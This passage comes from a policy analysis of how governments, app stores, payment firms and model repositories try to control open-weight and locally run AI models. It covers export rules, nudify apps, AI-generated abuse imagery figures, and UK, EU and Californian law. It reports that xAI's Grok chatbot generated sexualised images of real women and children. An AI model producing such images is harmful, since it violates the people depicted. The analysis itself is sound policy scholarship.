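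The November rule may do more to control models too large for most people's own machines. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from evading chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Data centres abroad now need a licence if they use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, adds that the data centres must identify their end users.

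A Chinese company that wants to run a very large downloaded model on rented chips may therefore have to pass a check that downloading the model did not require. The rule does not impose this check on a fraudster in California or on a company that has enough hardware of its own.

### Chinese models and the proposals of 2026

Export law also does little to restrict foreign open-weight models, because an American who downloads one is importing it. BIS does claim authority over some foreign products made with American technology. Its Diffusion rule would have covered foreign closed weights trained on controlled chips, but it exempted published weights. Even without that exemption, a Chinese developer could ignore the rule and publish without applying for a licence.

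On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that scored near the top of industry benchmarks. Within days, the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a plan to ban leading Chinese models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, such a ban could be almost impossible to enforce because the weights can be downloaded. It would be easier to enforce against American companies that host the models or build them into products.

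Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, American and Chinese, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and basing access to the US market on the results. This is fairer than a ban by nationality and would give companies a clear rule. But the proposal relies on companies wanting to sell something, and a developer can offer a model as a free download without access to a market in the usual sense.

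The government has so far chosen not to regulate open weights. In August it completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports that officials told AI companies that open-weight models were exempt, although the officials were considering extending the framework to cover them. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, so the reasons for the exemption are hard to judge. The exemption looks backwards for safety, because review before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw.

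Congress has focused mostly on hardware and remote access. The Remote Access Security Act had passed the House but not the Senate by mid-November. Lawfare reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to adversary countries, passed a House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January. An earlier bill, from the Biden years, would have made it easier to control exports of AI models themselves and let the Commerce Department bar Americans from developing risky ones with foreigners, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports*.

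### Whether to require licences for open weights

The main argument for export rules is that a licence comes before a model is released. Most other measures for downloaded models, from incident reports to bank checks, come after people have copies. A licence also applies to a developer that regulators can identify and that usually has a great deal to lose, and it would give someone outside the company a say in whether to release the model.

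Free speech is the most difficult legal objection in the United States to requiring a licence to publish weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A licence requirement is also a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken, which American courts rarely allow. The government could plausibly reply that weights work more like a machine part than an essay, because nobody reads billions of them to learn an idea. But researchers do study weights to learn how models work, and a court might protect publication for that reason.

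Licensing would also hurt users in allied countries. For closed weights, BIS could favour its 18 partners and refuse others. It could not do this with a public download, because a file that anyone in Japan can copy will soon be in Iran. BIS would have to approve or refuse publication for everyone, and a refusal would also affect hospitals and small companies in friendly countries that want to keep their data on their own machines.

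The third objection is that foreign developers would supply open models if American companies did not. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies backed an open letter in favour of open-weight models. The letter, as published by Microsoft (2026), argues that American leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem that spreads AI through every sector than on any single frontier model. If American companies stopped publishing weights, users could turn to Kimi or Qwen, and American officials would have even less influence over how the developers of those models test them.

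The companies on each side have commercial interests. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware that runs open models, while Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, sells access to closed ones. But TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a blanket ban and favoured controls based on a model's abilities and risk of misuse.

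The argument about foreign developers, like the marginal-risk argument, is weakest for the first model to reach a dangerous ability, because a refusal would then at least buy time. It would also weaken if China stopped supplying substitutes. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* discusses reports that China may keep its most capable future models within the country, and advises businesses not to assume that they will be able to download every new Chinese model.

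A narrow exception modelled on the gun-file rule would therefore be easier to defend than a general licence requirement for open weights. BIS could limit it to models that give substantial help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack in the kind of worst-case testing OpenAI did for gpt-oss. It would need to review such models before publication and lift the requirement once equally capable weights were freely available abroad. Most models that people run at home today would not need a licence, so the rule would not hinder their use for fraud or propaganda.

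## App stores as gatekeepers for AI apps

A government that has no power over a foreign developer can still put pressure on the company that distributes its app. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried this in June 2025 with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot Germans could install from Apple's App Store and Google Play. Outside China, most people get their phone apps from these two stores, so Apple and Google can stop an app's spread much faster than a court can. They can do this even when the app runs its model on the phone and no provider sees how people use it. But Apple and Google often know little about the models inside the apps they distribute.

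### Berlin's request to remove DeepSeek

Kamp objected to DeepSeek storing its users' data in China. According to its website, the company collected everything people typed or uploaded, along with details of their location and devices, and kept it on servers there. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows personal data to go to another country if the EU has recognised that country's protection as adequate, or if the company provides suitable safeguards. The EU has not recognised China's protection as adequate, and the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) concluded that DeepSeek had failed to show suitable safeguards.

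On 6 May the commissioner asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Regulators usually punish GDPR violations with fines, as heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* points out, but DeepSeek has no office in the EU. The Edge Singapore (2025) reports that Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. On 27 June she instead used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to report the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

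An Article 16 notice does not order a platform to act, but it can give the platform knowledge of illegal material that others put on it. Platforms are generally not liable for such material until they know about it. A notice has this effect only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, which is hard in a dispute about data transfers. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises an article in which the legal scholar Theodore Christakis argues that Berlin got the GDPR wrong. He writes that, under EU guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from Europeans is not "transferring" it. Kamp's case also rests on DeepSeek passing the data on to other Chinese companies that process it, which may answer Christakis's objection. Apple and Google would have needed specialist lawyers to decide who was right.

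Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) reports that by August Google had said it did not intend to remove the app and Apple had not replied. By the end of the year, both had refused to remove it. Kamp's annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025* of the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, says she planned to file a complaint with the stores under Article 20 and, if that failed, perhaps go to an out-of-court settlement body under Article 21. The stores decide such complaints themselves, and a settlement body can't bind them. Christakis would involve the stores only when a company has no EU base and refuses to cooperate, and would do so through an order under Article 9, which is binding and open to appeal.

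Removal is possible. DeepSeek disappeared from both stores in Italy in early 2025 after regulators there raised similar concerns, according to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek faces yet another country-wide ban*.

Removing DeepSeek's app from app stores in Germany would not have affected the company's downloadable models. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, along with smaller versions that run on a laptop. Running one of these offline sends no data to China, which avoids the problem Kamp complained about. A regulator worried about what the model can do, rather than where the data go, would gain much less from removing the app.

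### Apps that make sexual images of real people

The stores' main disputes of 2026 concerned a harm that is easier to recognise. In January, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Apple and Google defend their control over phone software by claiming that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly, and the senators argued that inaction would undermine this claim (MacRumors, *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps*, 2026).

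Apple chose to negotiate. 9to5Mac reports that, after receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage, Apple found that both apps violated its guidelines and told their developers to plan better moderation. It rejected the first Grok update as insufficient, warned that it might remove the app, and approved a later version. None of this was public at the time. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* relies on a letter from Apple to the senators that NBC News obtained. Apple's threat could work because xAI runs Grok on its own servers and could change it for every user at once.

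Smaller apps were a more persistent problem. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could easily make sexual images of women without their consent (Campaign for Accountability, *TTP Report*, 2026). In April the group reported that the stores' search functions led people to such apps. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google said it had suspended many (Tech Transparency Project, *Dangerous by Design*). That month Senator Jon Ossoff also wrote to Apple about the effect of such apps on children, including at a middle school where students had circulated AI-generated nude images of classmates (Office of Senator Ossoff, *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps*, 2026).

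In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, as Tate reports in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). Apple removed several apps soon afterwards, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026).

Many of the apps were still available in October. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) used four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. Researchers entered 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned, using AI-generated photos of women who do not exist. Apple blocked five of the terms and Google four, but the accounts could still reach 135 apps capable of making such images. These apps had 5.5 billion downloads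 in total, which is a poor measure of abuse because it includes everyone who installed a face-swapping or video app for ordinary reasons.

Better testing by the stores would have caught many of these apps. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports that 109 allowed nude images of people who had not consented, and another 16 refused only some attempts. Apple and Google employ reviewers who could run the same test.

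App review is less effective against developers who set out to deceive reviewers. In November, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like innocent tools but revealed a different interface after installation. Apple removed 19 of the network's apps, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026).

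### Reviewing an app that runs its own model

When a developer submits a photo editor with an image model that runs on the phone, reviewers receive the program, its description and the developer's answers to an age-rating questionnaire. They can also use the app and see what it produces. After they approve it, they depend mostly on complaints and press reports to learn of problems.

| What the store might check | App that uses a model on a server | App that runs its model on the phone |
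|---|---|---|
| The program | Yes, but the server can change what it does later | Yes |
| The weights | No | Yes if they come with the app, but not if the app fetches them elsewhere after review |
| The description and age rating | Yes, though both come from the developer | The same |
| Sample prompts and outputs | Yes, for the model in use that day | Yes, for the model in use that day |
| Users' prompts and outputs | No, but the server's operator can | No, and nobody else can either |
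| Complaints | Yes | Yes, but the developer may have no logs to check them against |

A model packaged with an app is in one respect easier for the app store to review than a hosted one, because its weights stay the same until the next update, which also goes through review. A developer who runs the model on a server can use a compliant model during review and switch to a different one the next day. However, when the model runs on the phone, nobody can monitor how it is used.

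The advantage disappears if the app downloads its weights later, which many apps have a practical reason to do. Apple has long limited the size of an iPhone app to 4 gigabytes, which a model with 7 billion weights would nearly fill even at 4 bits per weight. Apple's guidelines forbid apps to download code that changes their features, but weights are not code in the ordinary sense. Replacing them can still change an app just as much. PocketPal AI, a free app for iPhones and Android phones, lets people download open-weight models of their choice from Hugging Face. A reviewer who approves such an app can't know which models its users will run.

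A store could close part of this gap with checksums. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes it. The store could require a photo editor to load only weights whose checksums its reviewers had approved. A list of banned checksums would not work, because a developer could get a new checksum by changing a single weight. Apple and Google already offer to host large files for apps, including model weights, so the technical burden would be modest. But an approved list would let them decide which models people may run on their phones, and would effectively end apps like PocketPal unless the stores exempted them.

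Reviewers who have a model's weights still need to test the model, because nobody can tell from the weights alone which images it will make. A test with a few dozen prompts can catch an app that undresses people in images on request, but could easily miss one that does so only when the request is worded unusually.

The stores' existing rules mostly apply wherever the model runs. Google's policy, as quoted by 9to5Mac, bans "apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as pranks. Reviewers can look for such claims in an app's description, but if the developer leaves them out, Google has to rely on its broader rules against sexual content. Google also requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output from within the app. An offline app can save the report and send it later.

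Apple bans pornographic material in general, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment in October 2026, the company announced an explicit ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". Since November 2025, Apple has also required apps to disclose and get permission for any sharing of personal data with another company's AI. This rule has much less effect on local models, because an app that does everything on the phone doesn't share data.

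Removing an app from a store usually prevents new installations but leaves old ones in place. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps Apple and Google had removed still worked on its test phones. If an app depends on a server, the company that runs the server can stop it from working. A local app would keep working unless the phone's maker disabled it. Google can disable or delete installed apps through Play Protect, its malware scanner for Android. This is one of the few ways to withdraw a local model from people who already have it, but it works only while the model is tied to an app that Google can identify.

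### Laws that make stores pass on a user's age

Several American states want stores or operating systems to tell apps how old their users are. The Texas and Utah laws, both passed in 2025, require a store to verify each user's age, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it, and pass the user's age category to the developer. California's Digital Age Assurance Act is less strict and doesn't require anyone to show identification. From 1 January 2027, the operating system must ask whoever sets up a device for the user's age or date of birth, and give apps one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult.

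California's approach suits on-device AI because the app can get the user's age without a server. A companion chatbot that runs on a phone could read the age bracket and apply the time limits in Adam's Law without sending anything to its maker. The California law also covers general-purpose computers, where most of the larger local models run. The approach seems harder to apply to llama.cpp, since anyone can modify the source code so that it never requests the user's age.

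A federal judge blocked the Texas app store law on 23 December 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect, holding that it probably violated the First Amendment. He compared it to a law that made every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door, and Texas appealed his ruling. In June 2025, the Supreme Court had upheld a different Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. The app store law was more vulnerable because it covered all apps, including dictionaries and weather forecasts. A law limited to AI apps that produce sexual material would have a better chance of surviving.

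The objections to the Texas law would also apply to much of Utah's. The Utah law's main duties were originally due to start in May 2026, with families able to sue from the end of that year. California's law is easier to defend in court because it does not require identification or a parent's consent for each download.

These laws would not have solved the problem the Tech Transparency Project found. Its test accounts gave the boy's age truthfully, so Apple and Google already had the information an age signal provides. The apps got through because their developers had rated them as suitable for teenagers. Google's spokesman said in April that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on its store, but the coalition also bases its ratings on the developer's answers. California's signal goes to the app's developer, and somebody who disguises a sexual-image app as a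 photo editor is unlikely to act on it. Checking a sample of ratings for popular AI apps would probably protect more children than collecting more accurate birth dates.

### Ways round the store

The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple also lets some developers there distribute apps from their own websites. Mel (2026), in *Apple scheitert vor EU-Gericht*, reports that in July an EU court left in place Apple's status as a "gatekeeper" under the Act. Japan has required Apple to allow other stores since December 2025.

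Apple still checks apps from these other channels, but mainly for malware, fraud and whether they work as described. In February 2025 a pornography app called Hot Tub reached European iPhones through an independent store, AltStore PAL. Apple said it did not approve of the app and the EU had forced it to allow it. The Act lets Apple take strictly necessary measures to protect the security of its devices, but offensive images don't threaten that security. Regulators therefore can't rely on Apple to block an AI app whose content is unlawful in the EU, and have to pursue its developer or the store that carries it. For tools that make sexual images without consent, the EU ban that began on 2 December gives regulators a much clearer case than Berlin had against DeepSeek.

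Android has always allowed people to install apps from outside Google Play. In August 2025 Google announced that phones certified to run its version of Android would accept apps only from developers who had verified their identity. It planned to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and to extend the rule worldwide from 2027. After protests, it promised a way for experienced users to install apps from unverified developers if they accepted the risk.

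Verification establishes who made an app, not what it does. It would help police find the developer of a harmful local app distributed outside app stores, if the developer had used a real identity. It would also make it harder for developers with good reasons to remain anonymous, such as the author of an app for protesters, to do so.

Web apps don't need a store. Modern browsers let a web page use the device's graphics processor, so a site can download a small model and run it in the browser. The network Gangwar described included websites as well as apps, and a website stays up when Apple removes an app from its store.

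App stores have the least control over desktop computers. Apple and Microsoft run stores for Macs and Windows PCs, but people routinely get programs directly from developers instead. Both operating systems warn users about unknown programs and scan for malware, but users can ignore most of the warnings, and the scans aren't meant to stop programs like llama.cpp, which is not malware. Even the compressed versions of Muse Glimmer need more memory than almost any phone has. Apple and Google therefore have more control over small models, which can fit on phones, than over the most capable models people can run at home.

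### Fast enforcement by private companies

The case for using the stores anyway is that many people will install a free app but would never look for model weights or learn to run them. The schoolchildren in Ossoff's letter are a good example. If a store removes an app, a determined adult can find a replacement on the web, but a curious 13-year-old may not bother. Nobody has measured how many users give up and how many move to other tools, but small obstacles put people off, and there is no clear evidence that banned ChatGPT users have moved to local models in large numbers.

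Stores can also act quickly when they want to. Apple got changes from X and xAI while the senators could do little more than write letters. A store doesn't have to prove in court that an app broke the law, and its contract with the developer lets it refuse an update. This power is particularly useful when the developer is abroad or uses a false name, because the app still needs a place where users can find it.

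The same power can restrict lawful speech. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration agents, after the US attorney general demanded it. In 2023 it removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store as new rules on generative AI came into force. A government that persuades a store to remove an app can avoid giving the evidence and public reasons that a court would require. Sokhansanj values local models partly because activists can use them without a company's permission. Outside Europe and Japan, however, Apple must still generally approve any ordinary iPhone app that offers such a model.

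Apple and Google have commercial reasons both to restrict AI apps and to leave them alone. They offer their own AI products, so a strict rule for other companies' models could protect them from competitors. But they also usually take 15 to 30% of what users pay through their stores, which gives them less reason to investigate how people use the apps. The 135 apps in the October investigation had brought in $3.9 billion, though much of that probably came from innocent uses.

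The DSA addresses some of these concerns by requiring platforms to explain their decisions to the affected developers and allow complaints. The United States has no comparable general law for app stores, and Apple's private threat to Grok shows how little of their decision-making is public. Congress could require the stores to publish their reasons for removing AI apps and to offer an appeal, without telling them which apps to ban.

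Berlin's request also suggests that stores should not have to settle difficult legal questions. A store can reasonably decide on its own to remove an app that makes fake nude images of real people, and should do so quickly. But a regulator that wants a store to remove a general chatbot on a disputed reading of data protection law should issue a binding order that the developer can challenge. An order would be slower than a request, but DeepSeek's app stayed available for at least six months after Kamp's request.

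## Image generators on home computers and the sites that host models

In August 2022 the London company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. People could then make images with AI at home, without an app store or a provider. The model had about a billion weights, which take up roughly 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it could run on gaming cards that many people already owned. Gerganov began llama.cpp seven months later, so image generation provides the longest record of what happens when no provider can monitor a model's use.

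The most serious abuse in that record is the production of child sexual abuse images. Because there is no provider to rely on, lawmakers, and in one case payment companies, have targeted people who possess specialised tools, businesses that supply those tools and sites that host models.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

*Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, contains some of the most detailed public figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The foundation is a British non-profit that has legal permission to view such material and works to get it removed from the internet. Its analysts assess images and videos one by one and count those they judge to be AI-generated and to show realistic child sexual abuse.

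The problem's measured growth rate depends on whether one counts reports or images. The foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) counts reports, and one report can contain many images.

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | about 265 times as many |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | down about 35% |
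| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |

The 2024 total is calculated from the 14% increase that the foundation announced, and the still-image counts are each total minus the videos. The fall in still images is weak evidence that offenders made fewer of them. *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child, so finding or missing a single collection can change the annual total substantially. The rise in videos is too large to explain this way, and better video models are the likely cause. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

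Only about one in 635 of the 311,610 reports of child sexual abuse material that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed in 2025 contained realistic AI images. The true share is probably higher, because analysts can't always tell that an image is synthetic. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), they label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says that it is. Often they can recognise a synthetic image only because they know the child and that the scene never happened. A convincing image of a child whom nobody recognises may therefore be counted as a photograph.

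This error also affects police work, because investigators who look for a child in a synthetic image have less time to look for children in real photographs who may need rescuing.

### Local and hosted production

The foundation's annual figures do not separate images made on home computers from those made through hosted services. Some files contain metadata that identifies the model and software used, but it is often missing. The analysts find images where people have posted them, which may not be where they were made.

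The evidence that offenders prefer local models comes mainly from their own conversations. Analysts who monitor dark web forums found users advising one another against hosted services because a provider might keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who use such services for this purpose. The Internet Watch Foundation concludes that these offenders still prefer open models run locally.

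The forum users give monitoring as their reason for using local models. This is clearer evidence of motive than exists for propaganda, where the Russian network CopyCop may have chosen its own models only to save money. But monitoring may not have driven the forum users away from hosted services, because capable image models were available for download from the start and many of these users may never have used anything else.

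The forums are also an unrepresentative sample because their members care more about anonymity than most people do. A teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate is unlikely to take the same precautions. Hosted tools have produced illegal or abusive images too, as the complaints about Grok and the app stores' removals of "nudify" apps show.

Report Remove is a British service through which people under 18 can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports involving images that children believed had been faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. These reports don't show how many of the images came from AI generators on home computers, because the figures include ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and the child usually can't know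 which program someone used.

Nobody can therefore say what share of this material comes from home computers. The foundation believes its figures understate the problem, since people can keep specialised models on offline devices and exchange them over encrypted networks that its analysts do not see. If providers improve their safeguards and hosted production falls, the total might still rise, and the statistics would not show which of the two had changed.

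### The UK offence of having or supplying a tool

British law already prohibited making, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI, but not models specially adapted to make them. Analysts found 202 such models on a single dark web forum in December 2025, some based on images of known victims.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator". The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The prosecution must show that someone made or adapted the thing for use in creating such images or making them easier to create. "Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence covers both downloaded weights and hosted websites.

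Because of the words "made or adapted", a person who keeps an unaltered general image model on a laptop does not commit the offence merely because the model could produce an illegal picture. If they use it to make one, they commit the older offence concerning the image. The government states in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the new offence will not criminalise AI developers, is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, and will apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

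The Act provides several defences, all of which the defendant has to prove:

- Someone sent the tool to the defendant unasked, and the defendant did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This applies only to possession.
- The defendant did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what the tool was. This applies to possessing or supplying it, but not to making or adapting it.
- The defendant acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings.
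- The defendant acted for the intelligence agencies, or for the communications regulator, Ofcom, as part of its online safety work.

A separate power lets the government authorise other organisations to possess such tools for purposes such as testing. Without it, a charity or company that checked how easily a model could be adapted for abuse might have committed a crime. The power removes that obstacle to testing models before release, as OpenAI and others have done for weapons and hacking.

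Under a separate protection for websites, a service that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removed it promptly on finding out. A model repository therefore has no duty under this section to search its files, but it cannot ignore a credible warning. If it does, directors who consented to the offence or connived at it may also be guilty.

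The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but the offence in section 72 did not take effect then. Some sections took effect immediately and others two months later, while section 72 takes effect only when the Secretary of State makes regulations. The government had issued four sets of commencement regulations by mid-October. The official online text marks section 72 as prospective and gives no starting date.

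A second British offence covers tools for making fake intimate images, including images of adults. The official summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply such a tool, but not possessing it. In October the Home Office published police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Parliament has made it a crime to supply either kind of tool, but private possession is a crime only for tools meant to produce images of child abuse.

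### How police could find a tool on a home computer

A possession offence is one of the few rules that apply directly to a person running a model in private, because it doesn't depend on a provider, server or log. It also gives police a reason to act before they can prove that someone has made a particular image, or when the images have been deleted but the tool remains.

But police have to find the tool, and they may search a computer after a tip from a relative, a payment to a seller, or an investigation of a forum. A person who downloads a model once, uses it offline and tells nobody may never give them a reason to search. According to an estimate in the government's factsheet, up to 840,000 people in the UK have a sexual interest in children, and the authorities have not identified most of them. Only some of them commit offences, but the police could not search all their computers even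 if the law allowed it.

The same Act strengthens border searches. Officers who reasonably suspect that a device contains child sexual abuse images can require its owner to unlock it. They then scan it for files in a police database of known images, which takes about 15 seconds. In trials with volunteers, 70% of 44 devices produced useful intelligence. The sample was very small, and the travellers whom officers asked for consent may not have been typical.

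The scan detects only images already in the database, so it misses newly generated ones. The factsheet does not describe a scan for models. The scan may still lead police to an image generator indirectly, since many people who generate images probably also collect older ones. If someone refuses to unlock a device and has no reasonable excuse, officers can seize it for a full forensic examination, which could also reveal a model.

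Enforcement against individuals is easier here than it was for music copying because it has more public support. In a poll published with the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% of British adults said that the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The foundation was campaigning for such a rule and the question is easy to agree with, but it seems unlikely that many people would defend these tools. A relative who would never report someone for copying songs might well report them for using these tools to make abuse images.

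American law is less complete. The Internet Watch Foundation found no federal law that expressly prohibits the tools. Prosecutors can charge people who produce AI images of child abuse under the laws on child sexual abuse material, if the image depicts a real child, or under obscenity law. However, a federal district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of entirely synthetic images, though not their production. If higher courts agree, prosecutors who find such images on a person's laptop may have to prove that the person made them.

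### The EU's ban on sexual-image systems

The EU has acted through product law. The Digital Omnibus, which also postponed some of the AI Act's other rules, expanded the Act's list of prohibited practices to include AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model.

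The open-source exemption does not cover prohibited systems, so a developer can't escape the ban by giving a nudify program away. The ban clearly applies to an app sold for undressing people. Whether it applies to a general image generator that can also make such pictures will depend largely on the safeguards that regulators expect.

Two features of the Act limit the ban's effect on home computers. Like the requirement to mark AI output, the ban covers systems and not models, so the developer of a specialised model might argue that it has not supplied a system. The Act also exempts personal use, so a person in Turin who makes illegal images on a laptop is subject to Italian criminal law but not to the AI Act.

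A proposed revision of the EU's directive on child sexual abuse would go further, making it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess, distribute or offer an AI model designed to produce such images. The EU institutions were still negotiating it when the foundation published its report in March 2026. If they adopt it, the AI Act would cover companies that market these systems and national criminal law would cover the people who keep them, much as the UK's single offence does.

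### 35,000 models of real people

Many specialised image models are public, and most do not generate images of child abuse. Users publish small files that make a general model produce, for example, a particular drawing style or a particular person's face. Repositories offer these files for download alongside the general models.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute studied image models that imitate real people. They analysed the metadata of thousands of files on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site devoted mainly to image generation, without running the models. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, who ranged from world-famous celebrities to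 Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Many descriptions suggested that the models were intended for sexual images, although the sites' rules forbade such images of real people without their consent. The metadata can't show how many users made sexual images. Someone may download a model of an actor to make a harmless poster, and one person may download the same file several times. The study also misses anything people share privately. It is good evidence about supply, and it shows that the supply was concentrated on a few public websites that a regulator, a victim or a bank could easily find.

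### Civitai and the payment companies

Card companies and payment processors changed Civitai's content rules more than any regulator had. In April 2025 the site banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and tightened its rules on real people, citing pressure from payment companies. Its card processor still stopped serving it in May. Later that month Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, including harmless ones, and told users that potential new payment partners required the ban. It also mentioned new legislation in the United States and Europe.

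Civitai's ban on models of real people applied to all its users at once, without requiring searches of their homes. A woman who found a model of herself on the site no longer had to persuade a moderator that it was meant for sexual use. Removing a searchable public catalogue may well be enough to stop a person without technical skills or much determination from committing abuse.

The ban did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number in the Oxford study, though the two counts used different methods. The figure suggests that the ban reduced the public supply considerably, at least for a time, but also that a rule at one repository is much weaker if other repositories don't enforce it.

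Relying on payment companies has other disadvantages. They want to avoid legal risk and bad publicity, which is not the same as protecting victims. Their demands led Civitai to ban satire and ordinary portraits along with abuse. They do not have to publish their reasons or hear appeals, and they have no influence over a site that charges nothing and needs no donations. Apple's private warning to xAI raised similar concerns, but Apple at least examined the apps.

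In July 2025 Civitai also blocked visitors from the UK, a day before new duties to protect children took effect under the Online Safety Act. It said the cost and legal risk of complying were too great for a small company. The block made models harder for British users to find, but the models remained available elsewhere and on the computers of British users who already had them. Ofcom can fine a site that serves British users and breaks the rules, but once a site has left the UK, Ofcom has little power over what it offers elsewhere, including models that depict British women.

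### California's rule for model repositories

California's Assembly Bill 853, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, sets a separate duty for repositories, the sites and apps from which Californians can download the weights or source code of a generative AI system. Under the bill as signed, from 1 January 2027 a repository may not knowingly offer a system that lacks the disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act. These disclosures are mainly hidden data in images, video and audio that identify the provider, the system and version, and when the content was made.

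This treats the repository itself as a point of enforcement. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, the company that uploads a model counts as its provider, and the site has no comparable duty. The rule could influence many developers at once, because few would want to lose access to the largest repositories.

However, like the EU's marking rule, it is hard to apply to weights because users choose the program that runs the model. A repository could check whether the developer's own software includes the disclosures, but not what users run on their laptops afterwards. The Transparency Act also places its duties on providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. The developer of a downloadable model often has no count of its users, so it is unclear which models a repository would have to refuse.

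The word "knowingly" makes the duty manageable for sites that host enormous numbers of files, but it also lets a site comply while checking very little. The duty concerns only labels, so a model made to produce sexual images of a particular woman would satisfy it if the images carried the right hidden data. This data could help the foundation's analysts tell synthetic images from photographs, but the offenders they most need to identify are the most likely to remove it.

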